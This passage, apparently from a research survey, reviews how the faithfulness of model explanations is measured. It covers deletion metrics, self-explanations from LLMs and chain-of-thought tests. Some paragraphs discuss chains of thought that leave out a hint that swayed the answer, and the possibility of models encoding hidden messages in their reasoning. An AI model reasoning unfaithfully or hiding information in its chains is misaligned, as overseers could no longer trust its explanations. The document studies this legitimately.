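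In other cases, the highlight was incomplete. For a claim about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, the human highlight in a passage about the album left out the title and had almost no sufficiency.

In a third example, from e-SNLI, one sentence has a man who "sits" on a couch and the other has him "laying" on it. Deleting these two words removed almost all of the model's confidence in "contradiction" (comprehensiveness 0.999), but its confidence in that answer was also close to zero when it was given only the two words. A person would find them enough, and Carton and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned the expected rule.

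The scores also depend on what the model predicts for an empty text. The model for detecting personal attacks predicted "no attack" in that case, so an empty highlight was perfectly sufficient for that prediction and had zero comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the model's confidence drops when the entire text is removed. They divide comprehensiveness by that drop and rescale sufficiency in a similar way. If the classifier in the invented example gives an empty text a 0.50 chance of being positive, the full drop is 0.40, and the comprehensiveness of "wonderful" becomes 0.15 divided by 0.40, or 0.375.

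The scores also depend on the choice of model. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four, yet on five of the six datasets human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees). RoBERTa's scores kept changing during training even after its accuracy had settled. A better score for one model's highlights than for another's may therefore be weak evidence that the highlights themselves are better.

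None of this makes the human highlights wrong, since the annotators were explaining the label and not the model.

Carton and colleagues also compared accuracy on full texts with accuracy on highlights alone. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the model's accuracy rose when it received only the highlights, even though average sufficiency was 0.85 on their scale, which implies some loss of confidence. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell substantially but recovered when they trained a model on highlights alone, which suggests that the unfamiliar format caused much of the fall. However, human highlights cover close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones, where the marks are all in the hypothesis. A model trained on highlights could therefore learn to recognise the label from the amount and position of the marked text, and this may also have contributed to the recovery.

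Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, used sufficiency to select extra training data from 99,125 passages that specialists had highlighted in cancer pathology reports. The results were inconsistent. For one of their two models, a mild sufficiency filter raised the F1 score from 0.617 to 0.620 and a strict one lowered it to 0.610. Usefulness for training is not the same as faithfulness, but these results are a reason not to treat sufficiency as a general measure of a highlight's quality.

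### The advantage of long highlights

Neither formula penalizes length, so a highlight of the entire input can score well on both measures even though it doesn't show which parts of the input mattered. Its sufficiency is exactly zero, which counts as perfect, and its comprehensiveness is usually very high because deleting the highlight leaves no text.

Carton and colleagues check for padding by randomly deleting words from a highlight and tracking how quickly its scores fall. If sufficiency falls slowly, many of the words were irrelevant or repeated the same evidence. They found a lot of repetition in the human highlights for film reviews. A simpler safeguard is to give every method the same number of words. Sun does this and adds a random baseline of the same size.

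Length can also affect tests that don't use a fixed highlight. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined "soft" versions of the two tests, which other researchers had designed to make the altered inputs less unnatural. In soft sufficiency, each word's chance of staying in the input equals its attribution score, so a word with a score of 0.8 stays 80% of the time. In soft comprehensiveness, the chances are reversed, so the same word stays 20% of the time. The tester then measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change.

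Attribution methods produce scores in different ranges. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's average 0.2, the first keeps three times as many words in the sufficiency test and may win for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average, and they repeat the comparison for different shares. With Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The two tests can therefore disagree about which method is best even when all methods keep the same share of words on average.

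### Highlights that language models choose themselves

The tests are still used on current language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies both to six models, and notes that many implementations now replace words instead of deleting them, to keep the input length stable. But the formulas require probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. In 2023, Shiyuan Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to state its confidence as a number instead, and found the numbers too poorly calibrated to be useful.

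Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a version of the deletion test that needs only the model's answers. They asked a model to list the words it needed to determine, for example, the sentiment of a review. They replaced those words with a redaction mark and asked for the sentiment again in a new session, so that the model could not see its earlier answer. The prompt explained the mark and allowed the answer "unknown". The explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text.

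Results varied by model and task. Llama 2 70B gave faithful word lists for an entailment task and for simple questions about where a character was, but not for film reviews or story comprehension. The much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than every other model on film reviews. Results were similar when the models redacted the text themselves. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the redaction marks do not distort the test, but the evidence is indirect. The "unknown" option also weakens the test, because a cautious model that answers "unknown" whenever it notices a redaction would pass with almost any list of words.

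Fayyaz and colleagues found a more basic problem when they masked words and counted how often the answer changed. On e-SNLI, before any extra training, masking every word of the input changed none of the answers from Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B. The models were heavily biased towards particular labels, and Llama 2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs. Even an accurate highlight could not have passed the test, because the answer barely depended on the input. Excluding wrong answers, as Madsen and colleagues did, does not remove this problem, because a model that always answers "entailment" is right about every entailment pair.

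Fayyaz and colleagues then trained the models on the task, which made them more accurate and less biased. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI answers that changed afterwards.

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own list | 16.33 | 33.00 | 22.33 |
| Random words | 27.00 | 26.67 | 28.33 |
| Best attribution method | 50.00 | 46.67 | 46.00 |
| Human highlight | 50.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
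| All words | 68.67 | 57.33 | 81.33 |

For two of the three models, the words the model listed mattered less than random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the input. But the attribution methods did better in every case, probably because they draw on the model's internal calculations for the answer, whereas a prompted model writes its list as a separate task. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures should not be read as estimates for current models.

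Extra training did not always increase the share of answers that changed when the human highlights were masked. On short medical biographies, where Llama-2-7B was already accurate, that share fell from 50.47% before training to 20.35% after. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more of the surrounding text, so losing a few words mattered less. This is another case of redundant evidence, in which the same highlights score worse with a better model.

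### Training models to pass

Deletion tests that identify influential words can also supply training data. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, masked each word of an input in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. This is the comprehensiveness formula applied to one word at a time. They then trained two versions of Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, to name the word whose masking lowered confidence the most when asked for the most important word.

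The table shows how often masking the named word changed the answer, in percent.

| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 12.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 19.9 | 45.7 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| News topics | 24.8 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 28.1 |

Scores rose in five of the six cases. Training on the correct labels instead brought little or no gain in most cases, so training on the task alone does not explain the improvement.

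A score of 30% is probably close to the maximum for tweets, so it may reflect a limit of the test rather than poor explanations. In a sample of 1,000 training tweets, masking the words that Doi and colleagues had selected changed the smaller model's answer only 34.2% of the time. With two possible answers, if masking any single word can change the answer, masking the one with the largest drop will. No one-word explanation could therefore have passed for about two-thirds of the tweets.

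Better scores on the kind of test used for training are not surprising, so the wider effects are more interesting. After training on tweets, the 13B model also improved by 7.2 percentage points on entailment and 4.4 on news topics. When the smaller model could name as many words as it liked, its score on tweets rose from 21.6% to 45.1%. The larger model named words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it had not just memorised a list of emotional words. It may have gained some access to what drives its own answers, or it may have learned which words tend to matter to classifiers in general. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

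All these tasks have short, fixed answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) extends both tests to models that write longer text from source material. The highlight is a set of sentences in the prompt. The tester either removes these sentences or keeps only them, has the model write again, and uses a separate entailment model to check whether the new text still supports a given sentence of the original output. Removing the highlighted sentences had a limited effect whichever method had chosen them, because a language model can often produce plausible text from what it learned in training. It may therefore repeat a fact without the source, even if it relied on the source the first time.

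## Why deletion tests do not carry over to generated text

Both ERASER formulas require the rationale to be part of the input, so anyone applying them to a free-text rationale has to decide what to delete and what to keep. None of the obvious choices measures whether the model relied on the reason it gave.

### Both formulas applied to one explanation

Take the CoS-E question that begins "While eating a hamburger with friends" and asks what people are trying to do. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A person wrote it, but suppose that a model answered "have fun" with a probability of 0.90 and then gave this explanation. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

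To compute comprehensiveness, the tester removes the rationale from the input. The free-text sentence isn't in the input, so there is nothing to remove, and the score is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. A score of zero for a highlight suggests that the marked words made no difference. Zero is uninformative for free text because every explanation that is absent from the input gets the same score, whether it is an irrelevant sentence such as "The moon is full tonight" or a perfect account of how the model reached its answer.

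The tester could instead remove only the words that the explanation shares with the question, "a hamburger with friends". This leaves "While eating, what are people trying to do?" If the probability of "have fun" falls to 0.60, comprehensiveness is 0.30. But this is the score of a four-word highlight, so any explanation that shares the same words with the question would get it too. "A hamburger with friends usually ends in indigestion" also scores 0.30, although it supports a different answer. The words "indicates a good time" have no effect on the score, even though they connect the hamburger to having fun.

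Sufficiency has different problems. The tester keeps only the rationale, so the model receives the sentence about hamburgers and the three choices, but no question. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this changes the task. The model now has to pick the phrase that best matches a statement about hamburgers, and "tasty" is a reasonable choice. If the probability of "have fun" falls to 0.55, the tester can't tell whether the model originally had another reason for its answer or just needed the question.

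Some explanations could support more than one label when read without their input. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is not a person", which could accompany either "contradiction" or "entailment", depending on the two input sentences.

A good sufficiency score also doesn't show that a free-text explanation gives the model's actual reason for its answer. Suppose the explanation is "People eat hamburgers with friends to have fun." It contains the answer, so a model that receives it will almost certainly choose "have fun", and the score will be close to perfect. The score would be the same even if the model had originally chosen "have fun" only because it was the first option. Some tests of whether explanations help predict a model's answers correct for this kind of label leakage, but these corrections don't make sufficiency a test of what caused the answer.

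The last problem is background knowledge. To answer the question, a model probably needs to have learned that people enjoy eating with friends. That knowledge is in the model's weights, so deleting words from the question cannot remove it. Deleting "friends" only removes the cue for using it. A free-text explanation can state such knowledge, which is one of its main advantages over a highlight, but a deletion test cannot check that part of the explanation.

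A tester could try to remove the knowledge from the weights instead. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used an existing method, training a model to unlearn one step of its reasoning and then checking whether the answer changed. But this method alters the model rather than deleting part of the input.

### Human explanations without their questions

The reader models of Wiegreffe and colleagues also show how much accuracy drops when a reader sees an explanation without its question. One reader received only the explanation (and the answer choices, for CoS-E), while the other also received the original input. The table gives their accuracy on human explanations, so badly written model explanations could not affect the comparison.

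| Dataset | Explanation and input (% correct) | Explanation alone (% correct) | Points lost without the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 98.72 | 97.67 | 1.05 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 90.42 | 84.84 | 5.58 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 80.84 | 68.63 | 12.21 |

The explanations in CoS-E are not sufficient by themselves. Annotators had no reason to repeat the question, since they were writing for readers who had it. A low sufficiency score would therefore reflect this omission more than a model's reasoning. This is less of a problem for highlights on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review.

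The e-SNLI result looks like an exception, since the explanations alone are almost as useful as the explanations with the sentence pairs. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's instructions, which required annotators to write self-contained explanations. The wording probably helps too. Many of the explanations follow a few patterns that go with particular labels, such as "X is the same as Y" for entailment, and there are only three labels.

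A comparison with the input alone supports this. The gains that Wiegreffe and colleagues report imply that a model given only the sentence pairs was right about 91% of the time on e-SNLI, while a model given only the explanations was right 97.67% of the time. The explanations predicted the label better than the sentences they explain, which makes sense because the annotators knew the label when they wrote them. The same is true of CoS-E, where a model given only the question was right about 69% of the time on version 1.0 and 62% on version 1.11.

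None of these figures measures faithfulness, because people wrote the explanations and the models were predicting the correct answer. They do show that sufficiency depends heavily on how a dataset's writers worded their explanations. Asking writers for self-contained explanations can raise the sufficiency score, but answering without the question is still an unnatural task.

### Rebuilding an input from the explanation

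The input reconstruction test is the closest equivalent of the sufficiency test for free text. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) designed it, in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, to avoid giving the model an explanation on its own. They convert the explanation into a new input of the kind the task requires. If the model's answer to the new input differs from its original answer, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

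Free text has no word-by-word link to the input, so Atanasova and colleagues had to write separate rules for each dataset for turning explanations into new inputs. For e-SNLI, they used a list of templates that covers 97.4% of the explanations in the training data. When an explanation has the form "X is the same as Y", X becomes the new premise and Y the new hypothesis. They kept the new pair only if both X and Y were sentences with a subject and a verb.

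In one example, the premise describes many people standing outside a building and talking to each other. The hypothesis is "The people are having a chat before going into the work building." The model predicted "neutral" and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The rules turned this explanation into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", for which the model predicted "entailment". The explanation therefore did not lead to the same label when it was used alone as input. A better reason for "neutral" would have been that the premise doesn't mention anyone going into a work building.

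The test also works on ComVE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to pick the sentence that violates common sense. An invented example is the pair "She drank a glass of sand" and "She drank a glass of milk", with the explanation "Sand is not a drink". The tester replaces the sentence about milk with the explanation and checks whether the model still picks "She drank a glass of sand".

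Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on four T5-Base setups. The setups differed in whether one model or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation was based on the predicted answer. The table gives the range across the four.

| Dataset | Items the rules could convert | Unfaithful explanations, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 39% to 45% | 7.7% to 9.7% |
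| ComVE | 100% | 22.7% to 40.3% |
| CoS-E | None | Not tested |

The e-SNLI rates look low partly because the rules could not convert most items, so those items were never tested. Among the items the rules could convert, the failure rate is about 17% to 24%. The remaining gap between the datasets may be due to the rules as much as the models. ComVE's rule pairs an explanation with an ordinary sentence, which is unusual input for a model trained to compare two ordinary sentences.

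Atanasova and colleagues could not find a rule for turning CoS-E explanations into new questions. For example, it is unclear what question should be built from "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The test therefore cannot be used on the kind of explanation that adds the most to its input.

Where the test works, a failure is more informative than a pass. A failure shows that the stated reason, at least as rebuilt for the test, doesn't lead the model to its original answer. But an explanation can pass by giving any good reason for the answer, including one that played no part in the original prediction.

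### Deleting the inputs behind the explanation

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) keeps the two ERASER formulas but changes what the tester deletes. It tests models that answer questions about images and then explain their answers in a sentence. An attribution method scores each word of the question and each part of the image by how strongly it influenced the *explanation*. The tester deletes the top-scoring words and image parts from the input, or keeps only those, and measures the model's confidence in its *answer*.

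In the hamburger example, if "friends" had the most influence on the generated explanation, the tester would delete "friends" from the question. Comprehensiveness would no longer be zero by default, because the deleted word is in the input. The result would show whether the explanation and the answer depend on the same parts of the input, which is a sensible requirement for a faithful explanation. But it would not show whether the model uses those parts in the same way to produce both, or whether the explanation describes that use correctly.

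Ambsdorf checked the measures on several versions of one model, which has one module for answering and another for explaining. Normally, the explaining module receives internal features from the answering module. In one version, it received only the text of the question and the answer, so it had no access to the answering module's processing. Ambsdorf expected this version to be the least faithful.

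Instead, it had the best sufficiency scores (lower is better) for the question's words on both datasets. On VQA-X, a set of questions about photographs, it scored 0.129, compared with 0.221 for the unaltered model. On e-SNLI-VE, where an image replaces the premise, it scored 0.097, compared with 0.184. It did not have the best comprehensiveness score on either dataset.

The explanations were sometimes clearly worse. In one example, the image showed someone on a horse and the hypothesis was that a person is at a diner. The cut-off model generated the explanation that nobody can be "at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time", while the unaltered model's explanation referred to the horse. Ambsdorf concluded that it was unclear how useful the two measures were.

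Background knowledge is a problem for this method too, because Ambsdorf's measures do not distinguish words based on the input from words based on what the model learned in training. One explanation of a snowboarding picture mentioned snow, although the attribution scores showed no influence from the snowy surroundings. The model might simply have learned that snowboards and snow go together.

### Editing the explanation

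Another approach is to put the explanation into the prompt, where a tester can change it. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, adapted a procedure from Madsen and colleagues for this purpose:

1. The model answers the question with its own explanation supplied as a paragraph of context.
2. The model edits the explanation, with as few changes as possible, so that it supports a different answer.
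3. In a new session, the model answers the original question with the edited explanation as context.

The explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to the intended answer. In the hamburger example, the edit might change "a good time" to "an upset stomach", and the model would pass by answering "indigestion".

Passing shows that the model treats the text as support for an answer and will follow it. But the prompt instructs the model to consider the paragraph and answer the question, so the test is close to a reading-comprehension exercise. The model wrote its original explanation after its original answer, so that answer can't have depended on the explanation. Dhaini and colleagues themselves describe the test as a check of consistent behaviour that does not directly reveal the model's hidden reasoning.

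A failed test is also ambiguous. Suppose a model correctly answers that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level, and the edited explanation gives the figure as 50. If the model knows the answer well enough to ignore the edit and repeat it, it would fail the test, even though its first explanation might have been accurate.

Dhaini and colleagues used the scores to select explanations that would be useful as examples in prompts. They took the examples from questions that the model had answered wrongly, and had the model write a new explanation supporting the correct answer to each. Such an explanation may well be a useful example, but it justifies an answer that the model didn't give, so whatever its score, it doesn't explain the model's original decision.

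They also compared this test with a composite measure that averages three tests. The first is a similar editing test. The second checks whether the explanation contains the answers to questions generated from it. The third removes keywords and checks whether the model recognises that it no longer has enough information. In 50.4% of cases across six datasets and four models, the two measures disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful.

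The two measures disagree about half the time, as two coin tosses would. The exact figure depends partly on the cut-off for the composite measure, which counts an explanation as faithful only if its score reaches the 75th percentile for its dataset. Even so, a user who relied on one measure would often keep explanations that fail the other.

### Chains of thought as inputs

A chain of thought is a partial exception because it is part of the model's input, along with the question, when the model produces its answer. A tester can delete, shorten or edit the chain, and the answer may change as a result.

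With *x* for the question and *z* for the chain, the two formulas become:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x* and *z*) − *m*(*x*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x* and *z*) − *m*(*z*)

Comprehensiveness is no longer zero by definition. Measuring sufficiency is still a problem because it removes the question, so most tests keep the question and change only the chain.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early tests of this kind, mainly on a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. The model wrote 100 chains of thought, averaging only four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice datasets. The researchers cut each chain to every possible length, starting with zero sentences, and recorded whether the model gave the same answer as with the full chain.

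In a second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued the chain from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find what share of the whole population has at least four. In the original chain, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which is correct. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model then calculated 6%. This wasn't one of the choices, so the model picked the nearest one below it, 4.67%. In this case the model clearly used the figure in its chain.

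The table shows four of the eight datasets. Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake. The last column shows how much the full chain of thought improved accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Cutting the chain | Adding a mistake | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
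| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.69 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

On AQuA, the model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer without a chain more than 60% of the time. The figure was below 10% on ARC Easy and two other science datasets, where the model could answer most questions without a chain. But how often the chain changed the answer didn't closely match how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it reduced accuracy.

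Cutting a chain of thought short and inserting a mistake into it measure different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how the chain's role varies with task difficulty, treats early answering as a test of whether the model needs its chain, and inserted errors as a test of whether the chain constrains what comes next. A model might be able to solve a problem without a chain and still follow a mistake in the chain it has. This fits the results of Lanham and colleagues, whose scores were higher for mistakes than for cuts on all eight datasets. However, in their mistake tests the model also rewrote the rest of the chain, and random variation in the new text could have changed some answers.

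A chain might also help for reasons unrelated to its visible content. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains with rows of dots to test whether the extra text simply gives the model more computation before it answers, and found no gain in accuracy. They also paraphrased the chains to test whether the model encodes hidden, useful information in its choice of words, and the paraphrases worked about as well as the originals. These results are evidence that the meaning of the text mattered for that model, but they don't establish the same for later models.

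### What later tests of chains found

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) examines individual reasoning steps in three models on three tasks. The Llama and DeepSeek models depended on their chains of thought, while the Gemma model was highly accurate despite negative dependence scores. Steps after about the first 70% to 85% of a chain had little effect on the answer or made it worse.

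As *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* acknowledges, a low score for a later step can mean that the model made little use of it, or that the earlier steps had already settled the answer. It doesn't mean that the step was false or made up. Deletion tests on highlights have the same problem when the input contains redundant evidence. The paper's experiments used only 100 examples per task, and two of the three tasks were artificial.

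An advantage of artificial tasks is that the researcher knows what each step should be. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses them to separate two definitions of faithful reasoning. Under the weaker definition, a model is faithful if its steps and solution are correct. A model could meet this standard by working out the solution directly and adding correct steps that it didn't use. The stronger definition requires an intervention, in which the tester replaces a step with one that conflicts with the original problem. A model that reasons step by step will follow the replacement, while one that skips the step will still solve the original problem.

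Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, extended this approach to ordinary questions. They require three things of a faithful chain:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In symbols, the entropy *H*(answer | chain) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the chain is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer. In symbols, the mutual information *I*(prompt; answer | chain) is close to zero.
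- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

The terms do not quite match ERASER's. ERASER's sufficiency compares the model's confidence with and without the rest of the input, so it is closer to what is called completeness here. Jia and colleagues measure their sufficiency with a separate model that reads the chain, so the model that wrote a chain does not also judge it.

Each requirement can hold without the others. A chain that ends "so the answer is B" is sufficient for any reader, even if the answer was fixed before the model generated the chain. A chain can also be necessary but incomplete, if the model uses it to reach the answer but omits something in the prompt that steered the reasoning toward that answer.

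Jia and colleagues measure necessity and completeness by blocking the model's attention to either the chain or the prompt while it answers, and seeing how far the answer probabilities shift. Blocking the prompt isn't quite the same as giving the model the chain alone, because the model built its internal representation of the chain while it still had access to the prompt. That representation may contain information from the prompt that doesn't appear in the chain's words.

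The study compared these measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using difficult science questions with an added hint. It kept only the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to four language models acting as judges, Qwen's chains acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. But blocking the chain changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's, so this measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order.

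A possible reason is that the hint was still in the prompt. If the hint alone was enough to produce the answer, blocking the chain would make little difference, however openly the chain had acknowledged the hint. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the chain and in the prompt, ranked the models as expected. This is only one comparison of two models, and acknowledging a hint is only one sign of faithfulness. Still, in this comparison, the model whose answers depended more on the chain was not the one that acknowledged the hint more openly.

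### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls these two properties explanatory faithfulness and causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the explanation. An explanation written after the answer can be accurate but cannot be causally faithful.

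Tests that cut or alter a reasoning chain can show that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text is accurate. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) similarly separates how much a model's behaviour depends on earlier steps from which of those steps logically support the conclusion.

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer without fully explaining it. Zaman and Srivastava studied cases in which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had switched a model's answer, but the chain of thought didn't mention the hint. When they replaced each of these chains with three dots and asked for the answer again, more than 20% of the answers changed in many of their settings, and the figure reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one type of hint. Where the answer changed, the model had used its chain, even though the chain left out the hint.

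Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can describe everything that happens inside a model. They are right that not every omission makes an account false. But the chain would still mislead someone who needs to know whether the professor's opinion affected the answer, and no test of dependence would reveal the omission.

An explanation can also be accurate even if deleting it would not change the answer. A model may be able to answer an easy science question immediately and then write out the fact it relied on. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful. They regard the answer's dependence on the chain as useful mainly because it rules out one way for the chain to be misleading.

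Even when an answer depends on the generated text, people may not be able to understand that text. Siegel and colleagues point out that models could come to use words differently from people, by accident or because training rewards hidden messages. The answer might then depend completely on a chain of thought whose ordinary meaning has little to do with the answer. The AI company Anthropic likewise says there is "no specific reason" why a chain of thought must accurately reflect a model's reasoning.

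The distinction also matters for comparing models over time. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models depended less on their chains of thought in most of the tasks studied. Siegel and colleagues expect stronger models to solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Dependence scores on a fixed set of questions could therefore keep falling because the questions had become easy for newer models, even if the explanations were as accurate as before.

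## Comparing rationales with what people write and prefer

Deletion tests don't work on free-text rationales, so researchers usually compare a model's explanation with one a person wrote, or have it rated. The raters are people or language models used in their place. Both approaches measure plausibility, and a plausible explanation can still be wrong about what the model did.

### Scoring a highlight against a human one

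DeYoung and colleagues considered exact matching too harsh for highlights, so ERASER gives credit for partial overlap. One of its scores compares individual words. Suppose a person reads the invented film review "The plot drags, but the acting is wonderful and I left smiling" and highlights "the acting is wonderful" and "left smiling", six words in total. A model highlights four words, "wonderful" and "I left smiling", and three of them are also in the person's highlights.

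- **Precision** is the share of the model's words that the person also marked: 3/4 = 0.75.
- **Recall** is the share of the person's words that the model found: 3/6 = 0.50.
- **Token F1** combines the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / (0.75 + 0.50) = 0.60.

The other score, intersection over union, compares whole phrases. It divides the number of words that two phrases share by the number of words that appear in either, and ERASER counts a result above 0.5 as a match. "I left smiling" matches "left smiling" because they share two of three words (0.67), but "wonderful" doesn't match "the acting is wonderful" because they share only one of four (0.25). Half of the phrases on each side have a match, so the F1 score for phrases is 0.50.

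Unlike those two scores, Cohen's kappa accounts for chance. It measures how far the agreement between two annotators exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In the example, the person and the model treat 8 of the 12 words alike, a proportion of 0.67. Random highlights of six and four words would agree on 0.50 of the words on average, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.33, which is much less impressive than the F1 of 0.60.

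DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well people agree with each other:

| Dataset | Cohen's kappa | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.617 |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.654 |
| Film reviews | 0.712 | 0.799 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.854 | 0.871 |

This is good agreement, although the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. The figures for BoolQ, film reviews and e-SNLI are probably a little high, because they compare each annotator with a majority that the annotator helped to form.

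The human highlight is also only one of several reasonable choices. Annotators often mark only enough evidence to justify a label, so a model's precision falls if it highlights relevant evidence that the annotator didn't mark. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete highlights for some of the test data to reduce this problem.

### Highlights from language models

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares two kinds of model highlights with human highlights. Brandl and Eberle asked four models from the Llama and Mistral families to classify sentences from film reviews and then list the words that supported the answer. They also computed highlights for the same models with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the answer back through the network to the input words.

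Without a word limit, the models listed about 80% of the words in a sentence, while people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore told the models how many words they could choose. On the English sentences, three of the models then reached a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 with the human highlights, and Mixtral reached 0.32 to 0.35. The attribution method's agreement with people was slight at best.

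The models' own lists matched human highlights far better than the attribution method's highlights did. But when Brandl and Eberle masked the highlighted words and measured how far the model's confidence fell, the two kinds of highlight gave similar results, and human highlights did about as well as either. Agreement with human highlights was therefore a poor guide to how much the words mattered to the model. One reason may be that the attribution method often gave its highest scores to words in the task instructions, which the human annotators were not marking.

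Agreement also depended on the task. Brandl and Eberle repeated the comparison on news articles, where the models looked for signs of forced labour. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and Brandl and Eberle collected highlights only for correct answers.

### Highlights that a legal expert rejected

Human judgement can also conflict with the results of deletion tests. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They extracted highlights with MaRC, the method described earlier that searches for the best highlight for each input, and with ISR, which tries several attribution methods on each document and keeps the highlight whose removal changes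 the prediction most.

MaRC did best on the deletion tests, which measure much the same qualities it optimises. Its normalized sufficiency (where higher is better) was 0.61 and its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random highlights.

A legal expert then read only the highlights from ten cases. For each case, the expert judged whether the highlights supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to conclude there had been one. MaRC's highlights met neither standard in seven cases, and ISR's met neither in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or "000.8. on 28", and some stopped just before the legally important words. A second expert, who highlighted the same cases by hand, chose whole paragraphs or long passages that kept the order of events.

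The ratings come from one expert and cover only ten cases. They also don't show whether the fragments are a poor account of the classifier or an accurate account of a classifier that relies on scraps of text no lawyer would use. The deletion scores are evidence for the second explanation. Under either one, Namazov and colleagues have good grounds for concluding that the system is unsuitable for real legal decisions, which need proper reasons.

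### Why word overlap fails for free text

Two good free-text explanations may share almost no words, whereas two good highlights of the same text will usually share some. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, give the example of a picture with the question "Is the girl happy?" and the answer "yes". One correct explanation is "Because she has a big smile on her face". Another, which gives a quite different reason, is "Because her team just scored a goal".

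Suppose the sentence about the smile is the human reference. The sentence about the goal shares three of its seven words with it ("because", "her" and "a"), or 43%. The wrong explanation, "Because she has a big frown on her face", shares eight of its nine words, or 89%. BLEU, a machine translation metric, counts matching words and word sequences in much the same way, so it would give the wrong explanation a higher score.

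Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, point out that valid explanations can differ in their line of reasoning as well as their wording, and that a model may favour a line of reasoning that a person would not choose. A faithful explanation could therefore score badly because it describes the model's reasoning instead of the annotator's.

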